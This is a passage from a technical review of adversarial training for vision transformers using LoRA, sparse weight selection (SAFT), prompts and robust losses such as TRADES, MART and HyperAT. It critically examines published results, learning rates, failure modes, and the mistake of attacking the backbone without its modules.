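where $G$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the product and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the random entries in $A$. If $\sigma^2$ doesn't depend on the rank $r$, the first change is proportional to $r$. Many versions of LoRA include a factor of $1/r$ that offsets this to some extent, but Yuan and colleagues' formula has none, and they list one learning rate for FullLoRA, whatever the rank. The rank-8 module would then have started at a quarter of the speed of the rank-32 module, and some of the 1.84 points may come from faster training. The rank-64 module may equally have been past its best learning rate. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* (2026) finds that the best rate can stay roughly constant or fall in inverse proportion to the rank, depending on the initialisation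 and the scaling factor. A fair sweep would tune it separately at each rank.

*LoRA Without Regret*, a study of language models by the AI company Thinking Machines, tuned the learning rate for each rank. Low-rank modules at first learned as fast as full fine-tuning, then fell behind after a number of steps that grew with the rank, which is the pattern expected when a module runs out of capacity. Plotting the adversarial training loss for each rank of FullLoRA would show whether the same happens there. The final test accuracy can't show this because it also depends on overfitting.

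### Training scattered weights in place

A method that trains as few weights as LoRA, but doesn't limit the rank of the update, would help separate the effect of parameter count from that of the low-rank constraint. Wang and colleagues propose one, Sparse Adversarial Fine-Tuning (SAFT), which trains a small, scattered subset of the backbone's own weights and adds no modules.

SAFT begins with a calibration phase, one epoch of adversarial training over the training set. For every weight $\theta_i$ in the attention and MLP matrices, it averages the absolute value of the gradient on adversarial images:

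$$s_i = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\left|\frac{\partial L(x+\delta, y;\, \theta)}{\partial \theta_i}\right|\right]$$

The attack recomputes the perturbation $\delta$ against the current model throughout. SAFT then ranks the weights by $s_i$ and builds a mask $m$, with $m_i = 1$ for the top 5% and $m_i = 0$ for the rest. The main training run uses the same mask from start to finish:

$$\theta^{t+1} = \theta^t - \eta\,(m \odot \nabla_\theta L_{\text{adv}})$$

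Wang and colleagues report training 3.1 million weights in a ViT-B, or 3.6% of the model, and keeping the rest at their pretrained values. This count doesn't quite fit their description, since 5% of the weights in the matrices they search would be 4.2 million.

A rank-32 LoRA module can change every entry of a 768 × 768 matrix, but not independently. SAFT leaves most entries unchanged and sets the rest freely. If the selected weights are spread evenly, each row has about 30 of them, and a matrix with nonzero entries in that pattern usually has full or nearly full rank.

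SAFT edits the backbone itself, so it is a comparison case for inserted modules rather than an example of one. A user can still store only the weight changes for each task and add them to a shared backbone, but also has to store a mask recording which weights changed. At four bytes per changed value and one bit per backbone weight for the mask, this takes about 23 megabytes. Rank-32 LoRA takes 19 megabytes, so SAFT's smaller parameter count saves no storage.

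### Do the selected weights carry the robustness?

Wang and colleagues found that during adversarial training of a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, 5% of the weights account for 67.7% of the accumulated absolute gradient. The share is 61.9% on CIFAR-100 and 63.6% on TinyImageNet, a 200-class dataset of small photographs, but only 43.2% in a convolutional network.

They compare these figures with the 5% that a uniform distribution would give. A comparison with ordinary training would be more informative, since its gradients may be just as concentrated. A concentrated gradient can also be low-rank. For a single token, the gradient of a weight matrix is the outer product of the layer's input vector and the vector of error signals at its output. If about 22% of the entries in each vector are large, the products of those entries fill about 5% of the matrix, which still has rank one. Concentration alone therefore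 doesn't show that the useful update is sparse rather than low-rank.

Their second test sets weights to zero in a fully fine-tuned model. Zeroing the 5% with the largest gradients cuts accuracy under PGD-20 from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% cuts it only to 39.48%. Zeroing the large-gradient weights also cuts clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%, so they matter for much more than robustness.

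Zeroing a weight is also different from not training it, because zeroing removes the pretrained value along with whatever adversarial training added. A weight can be essential to the network without needing any change. A better test would reset the selected weights of the fully fine-tuned model to their pretrained values. If the robustness depends on how training changed those weights, this reset should remove it, and resetting the other 95% instead should leave most of it in place.

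The third test bears more directly on training. Wang and colleagues trained four models on CIFAR-10, each with a different 5% of the weights, but with the same schedule and random seed:

| How the 5% was chosen | Overlap with SAFT's selection (%) | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | About 5 | 52.32 | 11.92 |
| Largest pretrained weights | 5.27 | 38.32 | 22.18 |
| Largest gradients on clean images | 30.94 | 54.33 | 25.36 |
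| Largest gradients on adversarial images (SAFT) | 100 | 82.55 | 44.41 |

SAFT's selection wins by 19 points or more. The choice of weights obviously matters under these training conditions, but the conditions favour SAFT. To first order, a step of gradient descent on a set $S$ of weights lowers the loss by

$$\eta \sum_{i \in S} g_i^2$$

where $g_i$ is the gradient of weight $i$. A random 5% of the weights contributes about a twentieth of the total over all weights, while the 5% with the largest gradients contributes most of it. At the same learning rate, training on random weights can start up to twenty times more slowly.

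Xu and Zhang (2024) showed in *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* that a higher learning rate can make up for this in ordinary training. They fine-tuned a CLIP ViT-B on clean CIFAR-10 images and picked the best rate for each setting. Full fine-tuning reached 98.5% accuracy at a rate of 0.00001. Training a random 1% of the weights matched that accuracy at 100 times that rate, and training a random 0.01% reached 97.8% at 10,000 times the full fine-tuning rate. In their language-model experiments, training for longer also fixed runs whose rate was too low, which suggests that those runs were merely slow.

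So 11.92% is probably well below what training a random 5% of parameters could achieve. Robustness is harder to achieve than clean accuracy on CIFAR-10, so a tuned random selection might still perform much worse than SAFT. Rerunning the three controls at learning rates 10 and 100 times higher would show how large the gap is.

Wang and colleagues' starting model already classifies 96.26% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly, so its remaining clean loss probably comes from a small number of difficult images. The clean gradients may therefore be a poor guide to which weights matter for ordinary classification. This is another reason to doubt their conclusion that the selected weights are specific to robustness.

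### A selection that changes during training

Wang and colleagues also repeated the selection with other attacks. The sets of selected weights overlapped by 83% to 92%, even when AutoAttack replaced PGD. They conclude that the selected weights reflect a structural property of the model.

The selection is much less stable over time. After one epoch of SAFT training, a recomputed top 5% shared 95.65% of its members with the original mask, but by epoch 10 the overlap was 55.73%. It then levelled off and ended at 57.58%. Some drift is expected in SAFT because training reduces the gradients of the trainable weights and leaves large gradients on the frozen ones. But the top 5% drifted about as much in full fine-tuning, where nothing was frozen, with an overlap of 51.45% at epoch 20.

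By the end of training, SAFT had never trained more than two fifths of the weights that now had the largest gradients, yet the model was still robust. Wang and colleagues suggest that a smaller core within the mask accounts for most of the robustness. Many different selections of weights might also work, as long as their gradients are large enough for training to make progress. Updating the mask during training might help, as re-selecting layers did for Gopal and colleagues, but Wang and colleagues did not try it.

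### Fewer weights, and DoRA

If a small core is enough, SAFT should still work with a smaller mask. Wang and colleagues varied its size and also ran three low-rank methods on the same ViT-B and CIFAR-10:

| What is trained | Clean accuracy (%) | PGD-20 (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAFT, 1% | 81.51 | 43.71 | 40.82 |
| SAFT, 3% | 81.56 | 43.88 | 41.20 |
| SAFT, 5% | 82.55 | 44.41 | 41.61 |
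| SAFT, 7% | 82.66 | 44.71 | 41.68 |
| LoRA, 4.7 million parameters | 79.51 | 41.58 | 38.63 |
| LNLoRA, 4.8 million parameters | 79.59 | 41.79 | 39.07 |
| DoRA, 4.8 million parameters | 80.16 | 43.18 | 40.29 |
| All weights | 85.04 | 43.60 | 41.16 |

SAFT is the best evidence that small modules don't fall short merely because they are small. With a 1% mask, it trains at most about 0.85 million weights, less than a fifth as many as LoRA, yet is 2.2 points more robust than LoRA under AutoAttack. Increasing the mask from 1% to 7% adds less than a point of robustness.

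The table is less informative about how many weights robustness needs, because full fine-tuning does not set an upper limit on robustness here. It could in principle find any solution that SAFT can find, so where it is less robust, the cause must lie in the training. Wang and colleagues suspect that it overfits to the training attacks. Yuan and colleagues' full fine-tuning reached 48.26% on the same dataset, seven points higher, and even their smallest FullLoRA module scored 45.10%. Differences in training and starting weights between the two papers evidently affect robustness more than the choice between SAFT, LoRA and full fine-tuning within either paper.

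DoRA closes a little over half of the gap between LoRA and SAFT. It trains the length of each weight vector freely and gives only the direction a low-rank update. Changing the lengths, like changing the normalisation scales, can alter $W$ at full rank, so DoRA's total change to a matrix isn't limited to low rank. Its gain over LoRA is therefore some evidence that high-rank changes help. Wang and colleagues argue that the low-rank constraint itself must be the problem, because DoRA's direction is still limited in rank and it still trails SAFT, but rank alone can't explain the remaining gap.

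The gain may also shrink when the learning rate is tuned. In *Learning Rate Matters*, Lee, Ko and colleagues (2026) compared LoRA with nine variants, including DoRA, on language models. After they tuned the learning rate for each method, the best scores were all within 1 to 2% of each other. DoRA's 1.66-point advantage over LoRA in Wang and colleagues' test is no larger than that.

### Is the useful update sparse?

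Wang and colleagues conclude that the changes robustness needs are sparse rather than low-rank. Their experiments show that a sparse update can work well, but their case against low-rank updates depends on having trained LoRA properly. They list a single learning rate of 0.04 for all methods. SAFT changes the backbone's weights directly, so a rate that suits full fine-tuning is likely to suit it too, but LoRA usually needs a much higher one. If $A$ is initialised in a common way, with $\sigma^2 = 1/(3 \times 768)$ for 768 inputs, the first-step formula implies that a rank-32 module without a scaling factor initially moves $W$ at about 1/72 of the speed of full fine-tuning. Yuan and colleagues used a rate of 5 for LoRA and 0.1 for full fine-tuning, a ratio of fifty. Thinking Machines found a ratio of about ten for language models, with an optimiser that rescales each weight's step.

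A poor learning rate probably doesn't explain LoRA's whole deficit. LoRA trailed full fine-tuning by 2.5 points under AutoAttack in Wang and colleagues' experiment, and by 3.1 points in Yuan and colleagues', where it had its own rate. Clean accuracy differs more. LoRA was 5.5 points below full fine-tuning in Wang and colleagues' experiment but 1.3 points above it in Yuan and colleagues', as one might expect if the former had trained it too slowly. (Wang and colleagues also saw LoRA's robustness collapse on TinyImageNet, which Yuan and colleagues did not.)

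Even with a well-chosen learning rate, LoRA might underperform because it trains the product $BA$, not because the rank is too low. In some of Thinking Machines' experiments, large batches hurt LoRA more than full fine-tuning, and raising the rank did not help. They attribute this to how a product of two matrices trains. A similar effect in adversarial training would favour SAFT over LoRA even if the ideal update had a low rank.

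One could test Wang and colleagues' conclusion without training new modules. Subtracting the pretrained weights from those of a fully fine-tuned model gives the change that adversarial training made to each matrix. One copy of the pretrained model would get only the best rank-32 approximation of each change, and another would get only the largest individual entries, with the same number of values in both. If the sparse copy were much more robust under AutoAttack, that would directly support the conclusion.

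Inserted modules may still benefit from a search like SAFT's. In *Efficient Adversarial Training via Criticality-Aware Fine-Tuning*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) first identify the weights that contribute most to robustness, then apply parameter-efficient modules only to matrices that contain enough of them. They tune about 6% of the parameters and report a 4.3% loss of robustness compared with full adversarial training. The scattered weights only determine where the modules go, so the backbone can stay frozen.

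Rank 32 is a reasonable starting point for LoRA. If the result is disappointing, tuning the learning rate is a better next step than doubling the rank. Doubling it gained Yuan and colleagues only 0.18 points and adds about 19 megabytes per task.

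## Running the adversarial training

The training loop is the same for prompts, adapters and LoRA modules, but each needs its own learning rate. The choice of loss affects the balance between clean and robust accuracy.

### The procedure

1. Load the pretrained backbone and mark its weights as not trainable.
2. Insert the modules. Adapters and LoRA should start with no effect on the output.
3. Add a trainable classification head for the new task. On a robust backbone, adversarial linear probing gives it a good start.
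4. For each batch, run PGD on the complete model, with the modules and the head in place.
5. Compute the loss on the resulting images.
6. Update only the modules and the head.
7. After each epoch, measure accuracy under PGD on held-out images, and keep the modules and head from the best epoch.

With the plain adversarial loss and typical settings, the loop looks like this (`theta` is the frozen backbone, `phi` the modules and head, and `CE` the cross-entropy loss):

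```
best = 0
for epoch = 1 to 40:
    for each batch of images x with labels y:
        x_adv = x + random noise between -8/255 and 8/255
        x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
        repeat 10 times:
            g     = gradient of CE(model(x_adv; theta, phi), y)
                    with respect to x_adv
            x_adv = x_adv + 2/255 * sign(g)
            x_adv = clip(x_adv, x - 8/255, x + 8/255)
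            x_adv = clip(x_adv, 0, 1)
        loss = CE(model(x_adv; theta, phi), y)
        phi  = optimiser step, using the gradient of loss
               with respect to phi only
    if epoch is 35 or 38: divide the learning rate by 10
    r = accuracy under PGD on held-out images
    if r > best: best = r, save phi
```

The attack has to change raw pixel values. Pretrained models usually expect normalised images, and normalisation divides each colour channel by a standard deviation of roughly 0.22 to 0.25. A budget of 8/255 applied after normalisation would allow a change of only about 2/255 in the original image. Hua and colleagues avoid this problem by building resizing and normalisation into the model, so the attack's gradients pass through both.

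### Gradients through frozen weights

Freezing a weight means only that training doesn't update it. For a layer that computes $h = Wu$, backpropagation can produce two gradients:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial u} = W^\top \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial W} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial h}\, u^\top$$

The second gradient is used only to update $W$, so a frozen layer can skip it. The first carries the error signal back to earlier layers, and training still needs it for two reasons. The attack uses the gradient at the pixels, which has to pass back through all twelve blocks. The gradient for a module in block 3 also has to pass back through the frozen weights of blocks 4 to 12. In PyTorch, setting `requires_grad` to false on the backbone's weights skips only the second gradient. Running the backbone under `torch.no_grad()` skips both, so the attack can't get the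 gradient at the pixels.

Skipping the gradient for the frozen weights saves little computation. A forward pass, the gradient for the activations and the gradient for the weights each take about one unit of computation. Ten attack steps, each needing a forward pass and the activation gradient, then take 20 units. A full update takes three units, and an update of small modules takes slightly more than two, so the total falls from 23 units to about 22, or by about 4%.

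Measured times vary far more than that. Yuan and colleagues needed 27% less time for LoRA than for full fine-tuning on CIFAR-10, while Wang and colleagues found that a LoRA step took 46% longer (1.63 seconds against 1.12). If the code also computed the unused weight gradients during the attack, full fine-tuning would take 33 units, which would explain most of the 27%. Wang and colleagues' slowdown probably comes from LoRA's many small matrix multiplications, which graphics processors handle inefficiently. In their measurements, LoRA reduced peak memory only slightly, from 6.55 to 6.13 GiB, because the intermediate results stored for the backward pass take up most of it.

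Prompts can take even longer to train. Eskandar and colleagues' prompt runs took 15 to 18 hours, compared with 11 to 13 for full fine-tuning, even though they trained the prompts for only 20 epochs, half as many.

### Settings and learning rates

Published runs use similar attacks. In *Hyper Adversarial Tuning for Boosting Adversarial Robustness of Pretrained Large Vision Models*, Lv, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained LoRA modules with several losses, on a schedule close to that of Yuan and colleagues. In the table, SGD stands for stochastic gradient descent, and AdamW is an optimiser that rescales the step for each weight.

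| Source | Training attack at 8/255 | Optimiser | Epochs | Learning-rate schedule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | PGD-10 | SGD | 40 | Divided by 10 at epochs 35 and 38 |
| Wang and colleagues | PGD, steps of 2/255 | SGD | 40 | Divided by 10 at epochs 35 and 38 |
| Lv and colleagues | PGD-10, steps of 2/255 | SGD | 40 | Divided by 10 at epochs 28 and 36 |
| Hua and colleagues | PGD-7, steps of 2/255 | AdamW | 20 to 60, depending on the dataset | Warm-up, then cosine decay |

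*When Adversarial Training Meets Vision Transformers* (2022) recommends SGD over AdamW and reports that gradient clipping, which caps the size of each update, was necessary. That advice comes from adversarial training of whole transformers and may not hold for small modules.

The learning rates differ much more than the attacks. Yuan and colleagues used 0.1 for full fine-tuning, 0.5 for UniPELT (which combines LoRA with adapters and prefixes), 1 for training only the patch embedding or the normalisation layers, and 5 for LoRA and FullLoRA.

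Hua and colleagues searched for the best rate for each method and dataset. These are their base rates with a randomly initialised head, which they scale by the batch size:

| What is trained | Best rate on CIFAR-10 | Range over five datasets |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | 0.0005 | 0.0005 |
| Biases | 0.005 | 0.001–0.005 |
| LoRA | 0.01 | 0.001–0.05 |
| Adapters | 0.05 | 0.005–0.05 |
| Head only | 0.05 | 0.05–1 |
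| Deep prompts | 0.5 | 0.05–0.5 |

On CIFAR-10, prompts needed a learning rate a thousand times that of full fine-tuning, and the best LoRA rate varied fiftyfold between datasets. For biases, adapters and prompts, the best rate on CIFAR-10 was the highest tried, so a higher rate might have given better results. Hua and colleagues don't list separate rates for standard and robust backbones. If they used the same rates for both, some of the poor results from standard backbones may be due to badly chosen rates.

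Language models show a similar gap. *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) found that the best LoRA learning rate stayed near 0.001 for models of 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, at least ten times the best rate for full fine-tuning. Lee and colleagues explain that each method needs its own learning-rate search because the best step size depends on the curvature of the loss around the current parameters. Changing which parameters are trainable, or how they are initialized, changes that curvature.

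Initialisation accounts for part of the gap between the best learning rates for LoRA and full fine-tuning. *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning* reversed the usual initialisation by setting $A$ to zero and $B$ to random values, and used no scaling factor. The best LoRA rate then nearly matched that of full fine-tuning for most of the models it tested. Nobody seems to have tried this in adversarial training, where it could make the learning-rate search much shorter.

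A reasonable way to choose the learning rate is to try values across several powers of ten in short runs, compare their robust accuracy on held-out images, and extend the range whenever the best value is at either end.

### Five losses

The loss in the pseudocode uses only adversarial images. The alternatives add a clean image, a comparison between the two predictions, or both. Let $x'$ be the adversarial version of image $x$, $p_k(x)$ the probability that the model gives to class $k$, and $y$ the true class. Two quantities are enough to build all five losses:

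$$C(x) = -\log p_y(x), \qquad D = \sum_k p_k(x)\log\frac{p_k(x)}{p_k(x')}$$

$C$ is the cross-entropy, and $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the clean and adversarial predictions agree exactly.

| Loss | Formula | What the attack maximises |
|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | $C(x')$ | $C(x')$ |
| TRADES | $C(x) + \beta D$ | $D$ |
| MART | $C(x') - \log\big(1 - \max_{k \ne y} p_k(x')\big) + \lambda\,(1 - p_y(x))\,D$ | $C(x')$ |
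| ADAPT with cross-entropy | $C(x) + \lambda\, C(x')$ | $C(x')$ |
| ADAPT with KL divergence | $C(x) + \lambda D$ | $C(x')$ |

Zhang, Xing and colleagues introduced TRADES in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019). They split a model's error under attack into two parts. The natural error is the share of images the model misclassifies without an attack, and the boundary error is the share it classifies correctly but an attacker can push across a decision boundary. The first term of TRADES reduces the natural error, the second reduces the boundary error, and $\beta$ sets the balance between them. In practice, a few PGD steps to increase the divergence $D$ produce $x'$, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes. These steps must start from a slightly perturbed image, because $D$ is at its minimum when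 $x' = x$ and its gradient is zero there.

MART, short for misclassification-aware adversarial training, concentrates on images the model gets wrong even without an attack. It multiplies the divergence by $1 - p_y(x)$, which is 0.05 for an image whose true class has a probability of 95% and 0.8 for one at 20%, so the divergence counts sixteen times as much for the second image. The extra logarithm penalises confidence in the strongest wrong class. MART has no cross-entropy term for clean images, so one would expect it to lower clean accuracy.

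Eskandar and colleagues designed the two ADAPT losses for prompts. The cross-entropy version mixes clean and adversarial loss in the same way as early adversarial training, but uses a stronger attack. The KL-divergence version is TRADES with the attack aimed at the label. On CIFAR-10, with deep prompts and a trained patch embedding, the KL version raised accuracy under PGD-10 from 38.27% to 40.21% but lowered clean accuracy from 79.05% to 68.43%. Under AutoAttack it was weaker than the cross-entropy version, at 18.05% against 19.90%, and it was also weaker on CIFAR-100 and Imagenette. The cross-entropy version is therefore the better choice.

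It is unclear whether either ADAPT loss beats plain adversarial training. The plain and TRADES baselines for prompts did very badly, but Eskandar and colleagues crafted the training attacks for those baselines without the prompts, which is enough to explain the failure. Hua and colleagues used the plain loss with correctly crafted attacks. On CIFAR-10, their deep prompts on a standard ViT-B scored almost five points higher under PGD-10 than ADAPT with cross-entropy and a frozen patch embedding. Clean accuracy was about the same, and they used fewer prompts. The two set-ups differ in other ways, but these results don't suggest that prompts need a special loss.

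### TRADES and MART with LoRA

Three papers trained LoRA on a standard ViT-B and CIFAR-10 with more than one loss. All figures are percentages, and AA stands for AutoAttack:

| Source and loss | LoRA, clean | LoRA, PGD-20 | LoRA, AA | All weights, clean | All weights, PGD-20 | All weights, AA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, plain | 79.51 | 41.58 | 38.63 | 85.04 | 43.60 | 41.16 |
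| Wang and colleagues, TRADES | 86.26 | 40.22 | 38.00 | 86.24 | 42.88 | 41.38 |
| Wang and colleagues, MART | 66.66 | 42.31 | 38.00 | 75.91 | 48.73 | 44.73 |
| Yuan and colleagues, plain | 84.11 | 49.96 | 45.13 | 82.83 | 52.85 | 48.26 |
| Yuan and colleagues, MART | 84.82 | 50.77 | 46.01 | 83.65 | 53.62 | 49.02 |
| Lv and colleagues, plain | 87.87 | 48.63 | 47.25 | 87.22 | 50.25 | 48.55 |
| Lv and colleagues, TRADES | 86.37 | 51.69 | 49.07 | 85.70 | 49.94 | 48.09 |
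| Lv and colleagues, MART | 82.44 | 52.30 | 47.18 | 83.45 | 51.59 | 47.15 |

Wang and colleagues' results show the trade-off between clean accuracy and robustness most clearly. With TRADES, LoRA gained 6.8 points of clean accuracy and lost 0.6 points under AutoAttack. With MART, it lost 12.9 points of clean accuracy and gained 0.7 points under PGD-20 but lost 0.6 under AutoAttack.

The size and even the direction of these effects vary across the other papers. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, TRADES had the opposite effect on LoRA, lowering clean accuracy by 1.5 points and raising accuracy under AutoAttack by 1.8. In Yuan and colleagues' experiments, MART slightly improved both figures. Different values of $\beta$ and $\lambda$ could explain these differences, as could different learning rates, since each loss has its own scale.

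The table also gives two reasons to be careful with MART. In Lv and colleagues' experiments, it raised LoRA's accuracy under PGD-20 by 3.7 points but left AutoAttack accuracy unchanged, so testing with PGD alone would have made it look like a large improvement. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, it widened the AutoAttack gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning from 2.5 to 6.7 points. They suspect that MART's reweighting of individual images works best when all the model's weights are trained, but the gap did not widen in either of the other two papers.

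TRADES is a sensible second run if the plain loss lowers clean accuracy too much. A fair comparison needs several values of $\beta$, because each value gives only one point on the trade-off curve between clean and robust accuracy.

### Combining losses with HyperAT

Lv and colleagues combine several losses in a method called hyper adversarial tuning (HyperAT). The losses are those of plain adversarial training, TRADES, MART and DKL, which splits the KL divergence into two terms. A small network, called a hypernetwork, generates a different LoRA module for each loss.

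The hypernetwork takes learned vectors that identify the loss, the block and the position within the block, and outputs the LoRA matrices $A$ and $B$ for that position. Each training step picks one of the four losses at random, generates the matching LoRA matrices, attacks the model with the attack that loss uses, and updates the hypernetwork. Since all four losses train the same hypernetwork, an improvement learned with one can carry over to the others.

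After training, Lv and colleagues average the four LoRA modules into one. An extended version, HyperAT+, learns how much weight to give each module in each layer, using seven short rounds of training on a few adversarial images. The journal version, *Hyper adversarial tuning for boosting adversarial robustness of pretrained large vision transformers* (Lv, Fan and colleagues, 2026), also merges the modules adaptively.

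These are the 2024 preprint's results for a ViT-B on CIFAR-10, under its own column names. "Vanilla AT" is plain adversarial training, CW-20 is a 20-step attack with a loss based on score differences, and "LoRA (ensemble)" merges four LoRA modules that Lv and colleagues trained separately:

| Method | Clean Acc (%) | PGD-20 (%) | CW-20 (%) | AA (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla AT (Fully Finetune) | 87.22 | 50.25 | 49.51 | 48.55 |
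| Vanilla AT (LoRA) | 87.87 | 48.63 | 48.16 | 47.25 |
| DKL (Fully Finetune) | 85.11 | 51.59 | 51.38 | 49.21 |
| DKL (LoRA) | 83.45 | 54.21 | 51.81 | 50.40 |
| LoRA (ensemble) | 88.76 | 50.81 | 48.89 | 46.70 |
| HyperAT | 85.54 | 53.93 | 51.81 | 50.29 |
| HyperAT+ | 85.96 | 54.66 | 51.97 | 50.47 |

Under AutoAttack, HyperAT beats LoRA with plain adversarial training by 3.0 points and full fine-tuning with the same loss by 1.7. But an ordinary LoRA module trained with DKL alone is just as robust, at 50.40%. The extra robustness therefore comes mostly from the better loss, and HyperAT itself contributes about two points of clean accuracy.

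The ablations support this. Combining only plain adversarial training and MART gave 48.21% accuracy under AutoAttack. Replacing MART with DKL raised this to 50.38%, slightly more than all four losses together. Adding a fifth loss to the four gained 0.3 points.

Sharing a hypernetwork seems to help with merging. The ensemble of separately trained modules scored 46.70% under AutoAttack, lower than any of its four members. Modules from one hypernetwork are probably more alike, so averaging them is less likely to damage what each has learned.

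Lv and colleagues fully fine-tuned the model with each loss separately, but not with the same mixture, in which a loss is chosen at random at each step, and they didn't merge the resulting models. The comparison therefore can't show that LoRA modules are better than full fine-tuning, only that four losses with a hypernetwork can beat one loss without it. Even that didn't hold on the larger ViT-L, where full fine-tuning with DKL reached 51.13% under AutoAttack, slightly ahead of HyperAT's 50.87% and HyperAT+'s 51.04%, although its clean accuracy was almost five points lower. Full fine-tuning with a random loss for each batch would be easy to test, since it needs only a few extra lines of code.

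The single-loss baselines may also be too low, because Lv and colleagues list one learning rate of 0.1 for all experiments, a fiftieth of the rate Yuan and colleagues used for LoRA. The parameter counts are also odd. Lv and colleagues list 9.36 million for rank-16 LoRA on the query, key, value and MLP matrices, about four times what the formula for LoRA's size gives. HyperAT trains 18.26 million, or 21% of the size of the ViT-B. Their pseudocode includes the backbone's weights in the update step, but the text describes most of those weights as frozen, so it's unclear whether they stay fixed.

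A user with limited time would probably get most of the benefit by training one LoRA module with DKL.

### When training fails

Single-step attacks such as FGSM cut the compute needed for training several-fold, but they can cause catastrophic overfitting, a sudden collapse in which the model learns to resist the one-step attack but not stronger ones. In an experiment in *Understanding Catastrophic Overfitting in Adversarial Training* (2021), this happened around epoch 13, when accuracy under FGSM jumped and accuracy under PGD-10 fell sharply. This would look like an improvement if only FGSM accuracy were tracked, so a run with single-step attacks needs a PGD check after every epoch.

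Remedies designed for convolutional networks may not prevent the collapse in a ViT. *Blacksmith* (2023) found that several of them worked poorly in ViTs and proposed choosing at random between FGSM and a two-step PGD attack, which uses only the first half of the layers to save time. The evidence for small modules is mixed. Eskandar and colleagues trained prompts with N-FGSM, a single-step method that starts from strong noise, and got 77.95% clean accuracy but only 0.1% under PGD-10. The single step may not be the cause if they crafted those attacks without the prompts too. By contrast, Zhao and Bagchi lost only about a point when they used FGSM to train a robust Swin-B.

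In robust overfitting, which is slower, accuracy under attack keeps rising on the training images but peaks and then falls on new ones. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020), robust test error dropped briefly after the first cut in the learning rate and then climbed for the rest of training. Smoother schedules didn't prevent this, and their best results were worse than those of a schedule with sudden cuts. This is a good reason to cut the learning rate at epochs 35 and 38 of 40, so that training ends before much overfitting can set in.

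Small modules overfit too. When Hua and colleagues trained adapters on Stanford Dogs starting from a randomly initialized head, validation loss rose during training. Starting from an adversarially trained head let them use a lower learning rate, and validation loss then kept falling.

The usual protection is to keep the checkpoint with the best robust accuracy on held-out images. *A Light Recipe to Train Robust Vision Transformers* (2022) selects it by FGSM accuracy, which takes little compute. After single-step training, however, this could pick the epoch in which the model collapsed, so a short PGD attack is safer. The held-out set must also be large enough. Hua and colleagues held out 771 images for Caltech256, which gives a sampling error of about 1.8 points at an accuracy near 50%. For CIFAR-10, they report following the official validation split, but the dataset has only training and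 test images, so they may have selected checkpoints on the test set. This would make the results slightly too high.

A learning rate that is too low is easy to mistake for a module that is too small. The training loss falls slowly and is still falling at the end, and robust accuracy is low even on the training images. Wang and colleagues' LoRA run on TinyImageNet may be an example. At a learning rate of 0.04, it reached 55.53% accuracy on clean images but 4.89% under AutoAttack. Yuan and colleagues trained LoRA on the same dataset with a learning rate of 5 and larger input images, and got 45.12% on clean images and 18.42% under AutoAttack. This is easy to test by raising the learning rate. If the training loss then falls much faster, the module wasn't too small.

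When clean and robust accuracy are nearly identical and both close to chance, the model is usually giving almost every image the same label. Attacks can't lower its accuracy much further because its output barely depends on the image. Hua and colleagues' LoRA runs from standard backbones on Caltech256 fit this pattern. The learning rate may be too high, or the attacks may be too strong for a model that hasn't yet learned the task. A short training run on clean images at the same learning rate can distinguish the two causes. If the model learns normally, raising epsilon gradually is a better remedy than lowering the learning rate.

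## Checking that the robustness is real

A training run can avoid all of those failures and still produce a model that only looks robust. With inserted modules, it is possible to compute the attack on the frozen backbone and leave the modules out by mistake. This can hardly happen with full fine-tuning, which produces a single network. A backbone with prompts, adapters or unmerged LoRA can run with or without them, and both versions accept the same images and return class scores, so attacking the wrong one raises no error.

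### Two networks, two attacks

A classifier with two inputs can show the problem. It predicts "positive" when its score is above zero. The frozen weights are $(2, -1)$ and the trained update is $(-3, 0)$, so the complete model uses $(-1, -1)$. The input is $(-0.3, -0.2)$, its true label is positive, and the attacker can change each number by up to 0.3.

The complete model gives this input a score of 0.3 + 0.2 = 0.5, which is correct with a margin of 0.5. (The frozen weights alone would give −0.4, so the update has fixed an error.) To lower the score, the attacker shifts each input by 0.3 against the sign of its weight. The result depends on whose weights the attacker uses:

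| Weights used for the attack | Shift | Attacked input | Complete model's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen, (2, −1) | (−0.3, +0.3) | (−0.6, 0.1) | 0.5 |
| Complete, (−1, −1) | (+0.3, +0.3) | (0.0, 0.1) | −0.1 |

The first attack leaves the margin exactly where it was. The second flips the prediction with a change of the same size.

With more inputs, the effect of the wrong attack depends on how often the two sets of weights agree in sign. If the complete model's weights are all about the same size and the signs agree on a fraction $a$ of the inputs, the wrong attack has $2a - 1$ times the effect of the right one. It has half the effect when the signs agree on three quarters of the inputs, and none when they agree on half, as in the example. In a deep network, the same thing can happen at every PGD step, with gradients in place of weights.

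Making this mistake in the final test overstates robust accuracy. Making it during training does more damage, because the perturbations then no longer depend on the modules. Apart from the random starting points, one could compute and store them all before training. The modules only have to cancel one fixed kind of perturbation, and the loss doesn't penalize them for remaining vulnerable to others. If the final test repeats the mistake, the result will still look excellent.

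### What happened to the prompt baselines

Eskandar and colleagues measured how large the error can get. They trained prompts on a standard ViT-B and CIFAR-10 with existing adversarial losses, then attacked each model twice, first without the prompts and then with them. All figures are accuracies in per cent:

| What is trained, and the loss | Clean | FGSM without prompts | PGD without prompts | PGD with prompts |
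|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shallow prompts, plain adversarial training | 93.21 | 78.92 | 87.62 | 1.15 |
| Shallow prompts, TRADES | 89.79 | 79.65 | 84.87 | 1.01 |
| Deep prompts and patch embedding, plain adversarial training | 94.84 | 82.49 | 90.30 | 3.04 |
| Deep prompts and patch embedding, TRADES | 92.64 | 85.93 | 89.65 | 3.17 |

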